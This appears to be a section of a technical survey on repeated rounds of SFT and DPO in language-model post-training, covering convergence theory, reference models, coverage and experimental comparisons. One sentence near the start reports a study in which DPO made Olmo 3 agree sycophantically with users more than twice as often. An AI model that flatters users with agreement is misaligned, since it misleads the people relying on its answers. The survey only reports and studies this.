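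DPO can also introduce unwanted behaviour that later training stages don't remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stayed high through reinforcement learning.

Other recipes skip DPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning directly after SFT, on prompts whose answers a program can check. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a reward model for open-ended responses but still uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, so that the model being trained learns from its current responses rather than a fixed set of preference pairs.

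*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces a wider move in this direction. In 2024, open recipes commonly ran SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage, with SFT on filtered samples between two rounds of it. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialists with SFT and reinforcement learning, then train one general model to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities on responses the general model generates. None of the 2026 recipes in the survey lists a DPO stage.

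DPO remains in use outside those recipes. *What Broke & Why* still recommends it between SFT and reinforcement learning, to establish safety and style before training on task rewards begins. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) adapted Olmo 3's SFT and DPO stages for a safety experiment, using about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs.

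## What repeated rounds do in theory

An ideal round of SFT or DPO moves the model to a target distribution with an exact formula. In the next round, the updated model generates the samples, and in many recipes it also becomes DPO's reference model, so the target can change again. Whether these changes accumulate or converge depends mostly on what stays fixed between rounds, and less on the choice between SFT and DPO.

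### Repeated SFT

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse rounds of SFT on samples that someone has picked out as favourites. Their motivating case is an image service that shows a user four pictures and lets the user enlarge one. The enlarged pictures end up in public datasets, and later models train on them. In the mathematical version, the current model writes K responses, and the judge picks response k with probability

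$$\frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \cdots + e^{r_K}}$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If the next model fits the picks exactly, the new probability of a response y is its old probability times

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y_1)} + \cdots + e^{r(y_{K-1})}}\right]$$

where y₁ to y_{K−1} are the other samples. When K is large, the denominator is close to K times the model's average value of e^r. That average is the same for every response, so a round multiplies each probability by e^r and rescales the results to sum to one. After t rounds,

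$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{t\, r(x,y)}$$

where π₀ is the original model. This is also the best policy under the KL-regularised objective with a beta of 1/t. Three rounds of SFT therefore lead to the same distribution as one exact optimisation with a beta of 1/3, even though SFT has no KL penalty.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the best answer, C, is initially the least likely. The last column shows the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Entropy is the average of −log π, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

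| Rounds | A | B | C | Average reward | Variance of reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.925 | 1.92 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The gains in average reward shrink from 0.65 to 0.41 and then 0.16, because selection can only work on differences between samples. Ferbach and colleagues prove a version of this for the exponentiated reward:

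$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] \ge \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here r∗ is the highest reward that the original model can reach. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance, which goes to zero as the rounds continue. The bound is loose. In the first round of the example, the average of e^r is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.79, and it actually rises by 2.09.

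Entropy hardly changes in the first round, because C overtakes A while all three answers remain fairly likely, but it then falls quickly. A developer who checks the spread of outputs only after the first round could therefore miss a drop in the second or third.

In the limit, the model gives only the answers with the highest reward. If several answers tie for first place, they keep their original proportions, as correct answers do after a round with a perfect correctness filter. But the tie has to be exact, because repeated rounds can turn a tiny bias in the judge into a strong preference in the model. If a judge scores one of two equally good answers higher by 0.1, each round multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by about 1.105, and after 50 rounds those odds have grown by a factor of about 148.

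A small K, the number of samples per choice, slows this down. With two samples, one round takes A, B and C to 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30, and with four samples to 0.26, 0.34 and 0.40. No answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of K in a round, whatever its reward, so with four samples an answer that starts at one in a million needs at least ten rounds to reach 50%. Ferbach and colleagues therefore describe a small K as a form of regularisation. Best-of-N selection is stricter, because it always picks the sample with the highest score, however small the gap.

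### Fixed and refreshed references in DPO

An exact round of DPO multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β). If the original model remains the reference throughout, every round has the same target:

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \quad \text{for every } t \ge 1$$

If each round's model becomes the reference for the next, as in Pang and colleagues' experiments, the factors accumulate:

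$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{t\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a beta of 1, the second formula exactly reproduces the table above, while a fixed reference stops at the row for one round. With a beta of 0.1, each exact DPO round is equivalent to ten rounds of SFT, so a single round would take C from 0.2 to 0.9999, though real runs stop far short of this.

With a fixed reference model and judges that follow the Bradley-Terry model, drawing new samples each round doesn't change the exact DPO solution. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that this solution is the same for every sampling distribution that gives each response some chance. They also prove that if the judges deviate from the Bradley-Terry model, the solution depends on which responses the developer samples, even with unlimited data.

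With a fixed reference, later rounds still bring the model closer to its target. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified model whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. If each batch is large enough, the distance to the target shrinks by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

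Kim and colleagues consider refreshing the reference a mistake, because the model overshoots the target and eventually gives only the highest-reward answer. Whether they are right depends on the developer's aim. Concentrating on one answer does little harm if the reward is accurate and one good answer is enough. But if the reward is a noisy proxy for quality, or if users want variety, the KL penalty is useful, and refreshing the reference gradually removes it.

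They tested the prediction with REBEL, a relative of DPO that fits the gap between two implicit rewards to the gap between two reward-model scores. REBEL refreshes its reference every round. Their modified version subtracts part of the implicit reward the model has gained since the start, so each round trains mainly on what remains to be learned. Subtracting all of it would be equivalent to keeping the reference fixed. Both versions started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-adjusted score of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.

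| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, refreshed reference | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with subtraction | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

The refreshed version peaked in the third round, while the modified one was still improving in the fifth. This fits the theory, but the final gap is only 1.2 points, and a win rate does not measure how concentrated the model's answers have become. DPO with a fixed reference and fresh samples also improved in each of its three rounds, from 39.8% to 43.2% and then 45.4%.

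### Contraction towards a target

A mapping is a contraction if each application brings its input closer to some fixed point. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, present such a result for DPO with a refreshed reference. Their target π∗ is proportional to e^r, and they conclude that every exact round that changes the policy reduces the KL divergence of π∗ from it. The argument rests on an identity:

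$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{t+1} \| \pi_t) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[r]\right)$$

The divergence must fall if the last bracket is not negative. Li and colleagues say that it never is, because π∗ maximises the expected reward. But a policy proportional to e^r does not maximise expected reward, since it still gives some probability to worse answers. In the three-answer example, π∗ is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, with an average reward of 1.58. With a beta of 1, the policy passes that level in the second round:

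| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the policy | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 | 1.92 |
| KL divergence of π∗ from the policy | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The guarantee therefore holds only until the policy's average reward exceeds that of π∗. After that, the policy can move away from π∗ again and continue towards the single best answer, as the accumulation formula predicts.

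Li and colleagues' contraction result for SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, does hold. SPIN uses a DPO-style loss in which the chosen responses always come from a fixed dataset and the rejected ones come from the current model. An exact round gives

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1 - 1/\beta}\; \pi_{\mathrm{data}}^{\,1/\beta}$$

so the policy moves part of the way towards the distribution of the dataset, π_data. For a beta of at least 1, the KL divergence of the data from the policy shrinks to at most 1 − 1/β of its previous value. With a beta of 2, it at least halves every round. The policy cannot overshoot because its target is a fixed distribution, whereas a reward always favours going further. However, developers normally use much smaller betas than the proof requires. Li and colleagues set beta to 0.001 in experiments with their own variant of the method.

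### Combining SFT and DPO rounds

Ideal rounds of both methods multiply each answer's probability by a power of e^r. Suppose that a developer runs m rounds of SFT and n rounds of DPO, always sampling from the latest model and using it as DPO's reference. The result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\left(m + \frac{n}{\beta}\right) r(x,y)\right)$$

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so SFT first, DPO first and alternation all end at the same distribution. This formula is a consequence of combining Ferbach and colleagues' limit for SFT with the closed-form solution for DPO, and is not a theorem from either source. It assumes that

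- the same reward governs every round, and judges choose between responses as the Bradley-Terry model and its extension to K responses predict;
- the developer has unlimited samples and comparisons, including an unlimited number of samples behind each SFT choice;
- the model fits the target of each round exactly.

If an experiment finds that one order works better than another, these assumptions therefore don't hold exactly in that experiment. The same is true if restarting each SFT round from the original weights changes the result. Under exact fitting, the starting weights make no difference because the target depends only on the samples.

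If each SFT choice is between only two samples, the size of the SFT step depends on how varied the current answers are, and the order of SFT and DPO starts to matter slightly. In the three-answer example with a beta of 1, SFT followed by DPO takes C to 0.64, while DPO followed by SFT takes it to 0.67.

Keeping the original model as the DPO reference matters more, because an exact DPO round then always leads to the same target and wipes out the effect of any earlier SFT rounds. With a beta of 1, SFT followed by DPO leaves C at 0.53, while the reverse order raises it to 0.80. Using the SFT checkpoint as the reference, which is the usual practice, avoids this.

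Using different rewards for SFT and DPO does not by itself make order matter, because the exponents still add up, each with its own reward. The formula fails when the reward changes with the model. In Huang and colleagues' analysis of self-improvement, for example, the score of a response is its log-probability under the original model. Three exact DPO rounds with this score, a refreshed reference and a beta of 1 raise the original probabilities to the fourth power. If the developer recomputes the score from the latest model each time, the exponent doubles every round and reaches eight. In the three-answer example, A is the most likely answer at the start and also the worst. Its probability rises to 87% with the original scores and to 98% with updated ones.

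When a task has an answer key, as in mathematics, one ideal round of either method already removes every wrong answer. In theory, later rounds therefore change nothing, so any gains from them must come from real rounds falling short of the ideal.

### Partly refreshed references and cyclic preferences

Between a fixed and a fully refreshed reference lies a range of mixtures. Chen and colleagues study a reference that is a weighted geometric average of the current and original models:

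$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\,\rho}\; \pi_0^{\,1-\rho}$$

A ρ of 0 keeps the reference fixed, and a ρ of 1 refreshes it completely. A second setting, s, is the share of samples that come from the current model; the rest come from a fixed source. The paper's main results concern identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. An exact IPO round multiplies the reference probability of a response by e^(w/β), where w is the average chance that the response beats a sampled one. The formulas here follow DPO's convention for β, in which a larger value means a smaller change. The paper uses the opposite convention.

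Chen and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of IPO settle at one distribution, whatever the starting point, if

$$\rho + \frac{s}{2\beta}\left\lVert P - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rVert < 1$$

P is the table of win probabilities for every pair of responses, and the norm measures how far these probabilities are from 50%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Keeping more of the original reference, raising beta, and using more samples from a fixed source each make it easier to meet.

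Without such limits, the model may never settle. Suppose that three answers stand in a rock-paper-scissors relation, with each beating the next with probability ½ + c. If the current model mostly answers "rock", then most samples are "rock", and "paper" wins most comparisons. Training makes "paper" common, which gives "scissors" the advantage, and so on. Chen and colleagues show that the even split between the three answers is unstable under IPO if

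$$\rho^2 + \frac{c^2 s^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

The model then circles around the even split instead of converging to it. With a fully refreshed reference, this happens for any beta as long as some of the samples come from the current model.

For DPO, the second term is 16 times as large, so oscillation starts sooner. If each answer beats the next 75% of the time and all samples come from the current model, exact DPO rounds oscillate at any beta below about 0.58, even with a fixed reference. The usual beta of 0.1 is well below that. A fixed reference therefore guarantees a stable target only if the preferences are consistent enough for a reward to represent them.

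Consistent preferences lead to the other failure, collapse onto a single answer. Chen and colleagues consider preferences that follow a strict ranking and are stronger the further apart two answers are ranked, which includes all Bradley-Terry preferences without ties. With a fully refreshed reference, the probability of the top answer goes to 1, and from some point on entropy falls in every round. With a partly refreshed reference, every answer keeps some probability, but the top answer's probability can still come arbitrarily close to 1. Starting from a more diverse reference model does not prevent this in the long run, because the starting model's influence fades with each refresh.

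They tested these predictions on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they chose one quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a win probability. This gave 4,924 sets of four responses with consistent rankings and 118 with cycles. They then applied the exact update formulas for 3,000 rounds. In the cyclic sets, oscillations grew on average as the reference tracked the current model more closely or the updates became stronger. In the consistent sets, the same changes drove entropy close to zero.

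These simulations used real ratings but did not train a language model, so they cannot show whether a few imperfect rounds would get far enough to oscillate. The random choice of quality may also have produced cycles that a single judge would not. Even so, only about 2% of the sets were cycles, which suggests that collapse is the more common risk.

### Two kinds of anchor

SFT has no reference model, but a developer can anchor it by adding reference data to every round. These can be human-written responses or samples from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues give the reference data a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the selected samples the remaining λ/(1 + λ). The exact result of a round is then

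$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\, \pi_t^{\mathrm{sel}}(y \mid x)$$

where the last term is the distribution of the samples selected from the current model. Every answer keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of its reference probability, however many rounds follow. If half of the data are reference data (λ = 1), no answer can lose more than half of its original probability.

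A partly refreshed DPO reference gives no such floor. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, each round multiplies the exponent on e^r by ρ and adds 1/β. The exponent converges to 1/(β(1 − ρ)), so refreshing 90% of the reference (ρ = 0.9) has the same long-run effect as keeping it fixed and dividing β by ten. The table compares the two anchors in the three-answer example, assuming unlimited samples for each SFT choice and β = 1 for DPO.

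| Training, after many ideal rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on selected samples only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT with half reference data | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| DPO, fixed reference | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DPO, half-refreshed reference | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| DPO, 90% refreshed reference | 0.000000005 | 0.00007 | 0.99993 |
| DPO, fully refreshed reference | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The difference comes from the kind of average. If an answer has a probability of 0.5 under the original model and one in a hundred million under the current one, the ordinary average is about 0.25 and the geometric average is about 0.00007.

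The floor preserves bad answers as well as good ones. If 60% of the original model's answers are wrong and half of every training set comes from that model, at least 30% of answers will still be wrong after any number of rounds. Higher-quality reference data avoid this problem, but they must come from outside the self-training loop. The DPO anchor can remove bad answers almost entirely, but doing so also removes acceptable ones that score slightly lower.

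Ferbach and colleagues prove that SFT with reference data still achieves a higher average of e^r than the reference does. They also bound the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, but only if λ is below 1/(K − 1). With four samples per choice, selected samples must then make up less than a quarter of the data. They illustrated training with and without reference data on an image generator, using a classifier's confidence as the reward. When they trained on selected images alone, the mix of subjects became increasingly uneven, although the reward did not explicitly favour any subject. When real photographs made up two thirds of the data, the mix stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

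### Rare answers and coverage

The ideal formulas assume unlimited samples, so an answer with a probability of one in a billion still receives its proper boost. In practice, a model has to produce an answer before a judge can reward it. The relevant property is coverage, the extent to which the model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. Huang and colleagues measure it by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

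where y∗(x) is the best response to the prompt x. If the model gives the best response one time in 10,000 on every prompt, C is 10,000, which is also the average number of samples it takes to see that response once.

Their analysis treats the model's most probable response as the best one, which simplifies the mathematics, although that response may be wrong. They prove that the number of samples SFT needs grows in proportion to C and that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this dependence if it only samples from the original model and checks how probable the samples are. A DPO-style method that learns from pairs of the original model's samples also needs coverage. Because it learns from differences in score, it needs a clear gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best responses too. SFT on the best of N samples doesn't need this gap, since it selects the highest-scoring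 response however small the difference.

Deliberate exploration can change this. Huang and colleagues analyse XPO, a variant of DPO that draws fresh samples in each round and adds a bonus to the loss to encourage the policy to try informative responses. The number of samples XPO needs depends on the complexity of the model class, not on C. For models whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, C can grow exponentially with d, while the number of samples XPO needs grows only polynomially. This is possible because responses share features, so scores for some responses give information about others that the model has never produced. Switching from SFT to ordinary DPO does not provide this advantage, which comes from exploration together with the shared features.

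Exploration also requires computation. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) distinguish the responses that a judge must score from those that the model must generate. Exploration can keep the number of scored responses small without good coverage, but they prove that the number of generated responses must still grow as coverage worsens, by a closely related measure. They also prove, for the same linear class of models, that methods which explore only by changing the training objective, as XPO does, cannot both need little feedback and run in polynomial time. Their algorithm achieves both when coverage is good, by using extra computation to choose which responses to send to the judge.

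Ordinary repeated rounds offer a more modest benefit, because each round can improve the coverage for the next. Kim and colleagues compare DPO on one large batch from the original model with DPO on fresh batches and a fixed reference. With the single batch, getting within a distance ε of the target takes a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε², where C here is their own version of the coverage measure. With fresh batches, the total is proportional to C log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger, where R limits how far the target can be from the original model. If C is 10,000, R is 10 and ε is 0.1, then ignoring constants, fresh batches take about 46,000 comparisons and the single batch takes a million. The first batch must still be large enough to make up for the original model's poor coverage. After that, the model produces good answers more often, so it learns more from the same number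 of comparisons.

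## Experiments that compare SFT rounds, DPO rounds and alternation

Under ideal conditions, the order in which a developer runs rounds of SFT and DPO makes no difference to the final model. Real rounds do not meet those conditions, and only experiments can show how much this matters. Pang and colleagues tested their combined loss over four rounds but did not run repeated SFT for comparison. Wu and colleagues compared repeated SFT, repeated DPO and alternating the two on the same models and problems.

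The experiments used three pretrained models (LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B) and four sets of problems: GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions with five options) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks). Every run began with a round of SFT on the solutions supplied with the dataset. In each of the next four rounds, the latest model generated 50 answers to every training problem, the answers were sorted into correct and incorrect using an answer key, and training continued from the latest weights. SFT rounds used the correct answers, and DPO rounds used pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

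Each SFT round made three passes over its data. Each DPO round made one, with a beta of 0.3 and a learning rate five to ten times lower. The experiment therefore compares two training recipes that differ in the number of passes and the learning rate as well as the loss.

The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved when it always chose the most probable token. The last three columns show each schedule's best score within five rounds. The rows are ordered by correct answer coverage after the first round, meaning the average share of a model's sampled answers that were correct.

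| Model and task | Coverage | After round 1 | SFT rounds | DPO rounds | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MATH | 0.14 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA2, MATH | 0.17 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA3, MATH | 0.28 | 15.3 | 18.7 | 15.7 | 17.7 |
| LLaMA2, GSM8K | 0.40 | 41.6 | 53.9 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2, MBPP | 0.54 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA3, MBPP | 0.55 | 44.2 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
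| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.63 | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Mistral, MBPP | 0.63 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| LLaMA3, GSM8K | 0.80 | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| LLaMA3, CommonsenseQA | 0.83 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| LLaMA2, CommonsenseQA | 0.83 | 65.4 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 0.88 | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |

All three schedules helped in every case, but none was always best. On GSM8K, SFT rounds raised LLaMA2's accuracy by 12.3 points and DPO rounds by 6.9. For Mistral, DPO rounds gained more than SFT rounds, and alternation gained the most. Averaged over all 12 cases, alternation reached 48.3%, DPO rounds 47.3% and SFT rounds 47.0%. Alternation was also the safest choice, since it came first or second every time.

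Accuracy levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Each score is the best of several rounds, chosen on the test set itself, so all the scores are a little too high. Some of the differences are also tiny. Mistral solved only six more of the 500 MBPP test problems with DPO rounds than with SFT rounds, and Wu and colleagues report no repeat runs.

### A rule based on coverage

Wu and colleagues propose that SFT rounds work best when coverage is 0.5 or lower, and that DPO rounds or alternation work best above that. Their coverage is a different measure from Huang and colleagues' coverage. The rule fits 11 of the 12 cases. The exception is Mistral on MATH, where alternation beat SFT rounds by 2.2 points, or 110 of the 5,000 test problems. In the three low-coverage cases that SFT rounds won, they beat alternation by only about one point. Mistral's starting score on MATH is uncertain,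 because the paper's table gives 11.6%, while the gains in its graphs imply 13.9%.

If the choice is only between SFT rounds and DPO rounds, the rule fits all 12 cases, although the two are practically tied for Mistral on MATH. The exact threshold is arbitrary, since no case has coverage between 0.40 and 0.54. Three of the four low-coverage cases are also on MATH, so the results may partly reflect competition mathematics rather than coverage.

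The coverage figures are puzzlingly high. For LLaMA2 on MBPP, 54% of sampled programs are supposedly correct, yet the model's most probable program is correct for only 19% of test problems. Random sampling should not help that much. The paper's main text defines coverage on the test problems, but an appendix also describes it as a success rate on the training set. Measuring it on the training set would explain the high figures, because the model had just trained on solutions to those problems. If test accuracy after the first round replaces coverage, the three MBPP cases fall below 0.5 and the rule fits only 8 of the 12 cases.

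The difference in gradients described earlier may explain the pattern, since SFT gives relatively more weight to problems the model usually fails and DPO to those it usually solves. Wu and colleagues call the link with coverage preliminary and offer no theory for it.

Later results from single rounds of DPO only partly fit the rule. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, drew eight solutions to each MATH training problem and paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. On a 500-problem MATH test, one round of DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 64.2% to 74.2% but lowered LLaMA3.1-8B from 21.6% to 20.0%, and both results fit the rule. However, Qwen2.5-3B started almost as high as the larger Qwen model and rose only from 61.2% to 63.8%, so a good starting success rate does not guarantee a large gain from DPO.

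### New skills or more reliable old ones

Wu and colleagues tested whether higher accuracy meant that a model had learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or that it now more often gave answers it could already produce. They collected the test problems that Mistral solved in a later round but not after the first, and let the first-round model try each one up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them, whichever schedule had produced the later model.

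One success in 64 attempts is easy to achieve, though. On CommonsenseQA, a model guessing at random among five options will almost certainly pick the right one within 64 tries, so the test is uninformative there. On the other tasks, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success. Raising that 5% to near certainty is a large improvement for anyone who wants a single answer. The test does show that few of the newly solved problems had been entirely out of reach.

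Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stricter limit of eight attempts. The DPO round raised Qwen2.5-7B's single-answer accuracy on MATH by 10 points, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, going from 87.8% to 87.6%.

Mistral's answers also became less varied. Wu and colleagues sampled 50 answers per problem after each round and measured their variety in three ways: the share of distinct word sequences up to five words long, the average difference in meaning according to a sentence-embedding model, and, for mathematics, the share of distinct equations. All three measures fell under every schedule, for both correct and incorrect answers. DPO rounds preserved slightly more variety in meaning than SFT rounds.

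For SFT, the sampling temperature could account for part of this loss. Sampling at a temperature of 0.75 raises the relative odds between two tokens to the power of 1/0.75, and an ideal round of SFT trains these sharper odds into the model. If a model chooses between two equally correct tokens with odds of 3 to 1, four such rounds turn the odds into 32 to 1. Wu and colleagues kept the same temperature throughout, so their experiment can't separate this effect from the effects of selection and training.

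### Transfer to harder problems

Wu and colleagues also tested whether training on easy problems improves accuracy on harder ones. They trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on the algebra problems in MATH, which have five difficulty levels. SFT rounds and alternation lowered overall accuracy on these problems as training went on, while DPO rounds raised it.

They then looked at how the results differed by level, using a measure they call group disparity:

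$$\frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

The disparity grew under all three schedules. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO rounds improved accuracy on the easier problems at the expense of the harder ones, but a growing disparity alone doesn't show that accuracy on the harder problems fell. If accuracy on level 1 rises from 40% to 50% and accuracy on level 5 stays at 5%, the disparity still grows from 0.875 to 0.9.

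The SFT and DPO schedules started from the same first-round model and used the same answer key, so the harm from SFT rounds did not come from a worse starting point or a worse judge. It may come from SFT's larger changes to the weights, since SFT trained for three passes at a higher learning rate. An experiment could test this explanation by matching the two schedules on KL divergence from the first-round model.

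### Selected answers against pairs, and a different kind of alternation

A more recent experiment isolates the effect of the rejected responses. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct a short text from an activation, the list of numbers that a language model computes internally after reading the text. For each activation, the model in training wrote eight reconstructions. Each reconstruction's score depended on how well a separate language model could answer questions about the original text from that reconstruction alone, and on whether it had the correct names and numbers. The best and worst reconstructions formed a preference pair if their scores differed enough.

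DPO trained on both responses in each pair, while a control run used SFT on the chosen response only. All scores range from 0 to 1.

| | Main point of the text | Details | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| SFT on chosen reconstructions | 0.257 | 0.344 | 0.245 |
| One round of DPO | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

SFT on the best of eight samples barely helped, while DPO on the same samples helped considerably. The gain is unlikely to be luck, since DPO raised the first score by an average of 0.089 over five repeats with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. SFT did better on names and numbers, where DPO slightly lowered the score. The developers of Olmo 3 saw a similar difference between SFT and DPO, but with responses from other models. Zhao and colleagues' result shows that the rejected responses can matter just as much when a model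 trains on its own samples.

In other runs, scores kept rising with further rounds of DPO, but these runs had no repeated SFT for comparison. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reading the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on main points and details rose from 0.389 to 0.472 after one round and 0.624 after four. But the reconstructions also grew from 29 words to 48 on average, and the share with heavy repetition rose from 1.5% to 36.6%. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose the number of rounds, up to a maximum of six, by performance on separate validation data.

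In *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) alternated DPO with distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's token probabilities. The teacher was the model from the previous DPO stage, and the student was the original pretrained model, Qwen2.5-3B. The training texts stayed the same throughout. At each position in a text, distillation raised the student's probability for the next token if it was below the teacher's, and lowered it if it was above. It also lowered the student's probability for other tokens where it was higher than the teacher's.

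The table shows the win rates after each stage on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, a similar test. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for length.

| Stage | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| DPO | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Distillation from the DPO model | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| DPO | 16.3% | 13.7% |
| Distillation from the latest DPO model | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| DPO | 20.6% | 14.1% |

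On Arena-Hard, both distillation stages produced a student that scored higher than its teacher, so the supervised stages added to the gains. On AlpacaEval 2, however, the second distillation stage brought a small loss. Zhu and colleagues did not run DPO-only or distillation-only schedules of the same length, so the results can't show that alternation itself was responsible for the gains. One stage of distillation from a stronger, 7-billion-parameter teacher, followed by one stage of DPO, reached 25.1% on Arena-Hard, which is better than the whole self-training sequence.

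### When the judge is unreliable

Human judges and reward models make many more mistakes than an answer key does. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied repeated training when both the SFT examples and the comparisons contain errors. They simulated a weak supervisor with a small language model. One version wrote flawed example answers, and another judged which of two responses was better, often wrongly. They then used this supervision to train a larger model, with 7 or 70 billion parameters, on school mathematics, database queries or safe instruction following.

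After SFT on the flawed examples, the larger model was more accurate than the small model that had generated them. Repeated DPO then improved the larger model little or not at all and sometimes made it worse, even though every round used new samples from the latest model.

Ye and colleagues proposed iterative label refinement, which instead uses the same kind of comparisons to improve the SFT data. Each round works as follows.

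1. Split the SFT data in half and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot simply repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing answer if the judge prefers the new one. At most 15% of the answers change in a round.
4. Train a new model on the updated data, starting from the pretrained weights.

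A judge can improve the data without being very accurate. Suppose that for 20% of prompts the new answer is right and the old one wrong, and that for another 20% the reverse is true. If there is no cap on replacements, a judge that picks the right answer 60% of the time corrects 12% of the dataset and spoils 8%, a net gain of 4 percentage points. The judge is still necessary, because the models got worse when Ye and colleagues replaced old answers with new ones without comparing them.

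Label refinement beat repeated DPO in all four combinations of model and task. Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to conflicting requirements for beta. Correcting the errors that the model had learned from the flawed examples required large changes, and therefore a small beta. With a small beta, however, the model also learned the judge's mistakes, and only a narrow range of larger values brought any improvement. Refinement changed the model more than DPO did, even after one round, without the same loss of accuracy.

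A test with human workers gave a similar result. The workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and up to a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved steadily with label refinement. With DPO, it improved quickly and then stalled when beta was small, and improved slowly when beta was large. One hurried worker had explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation.

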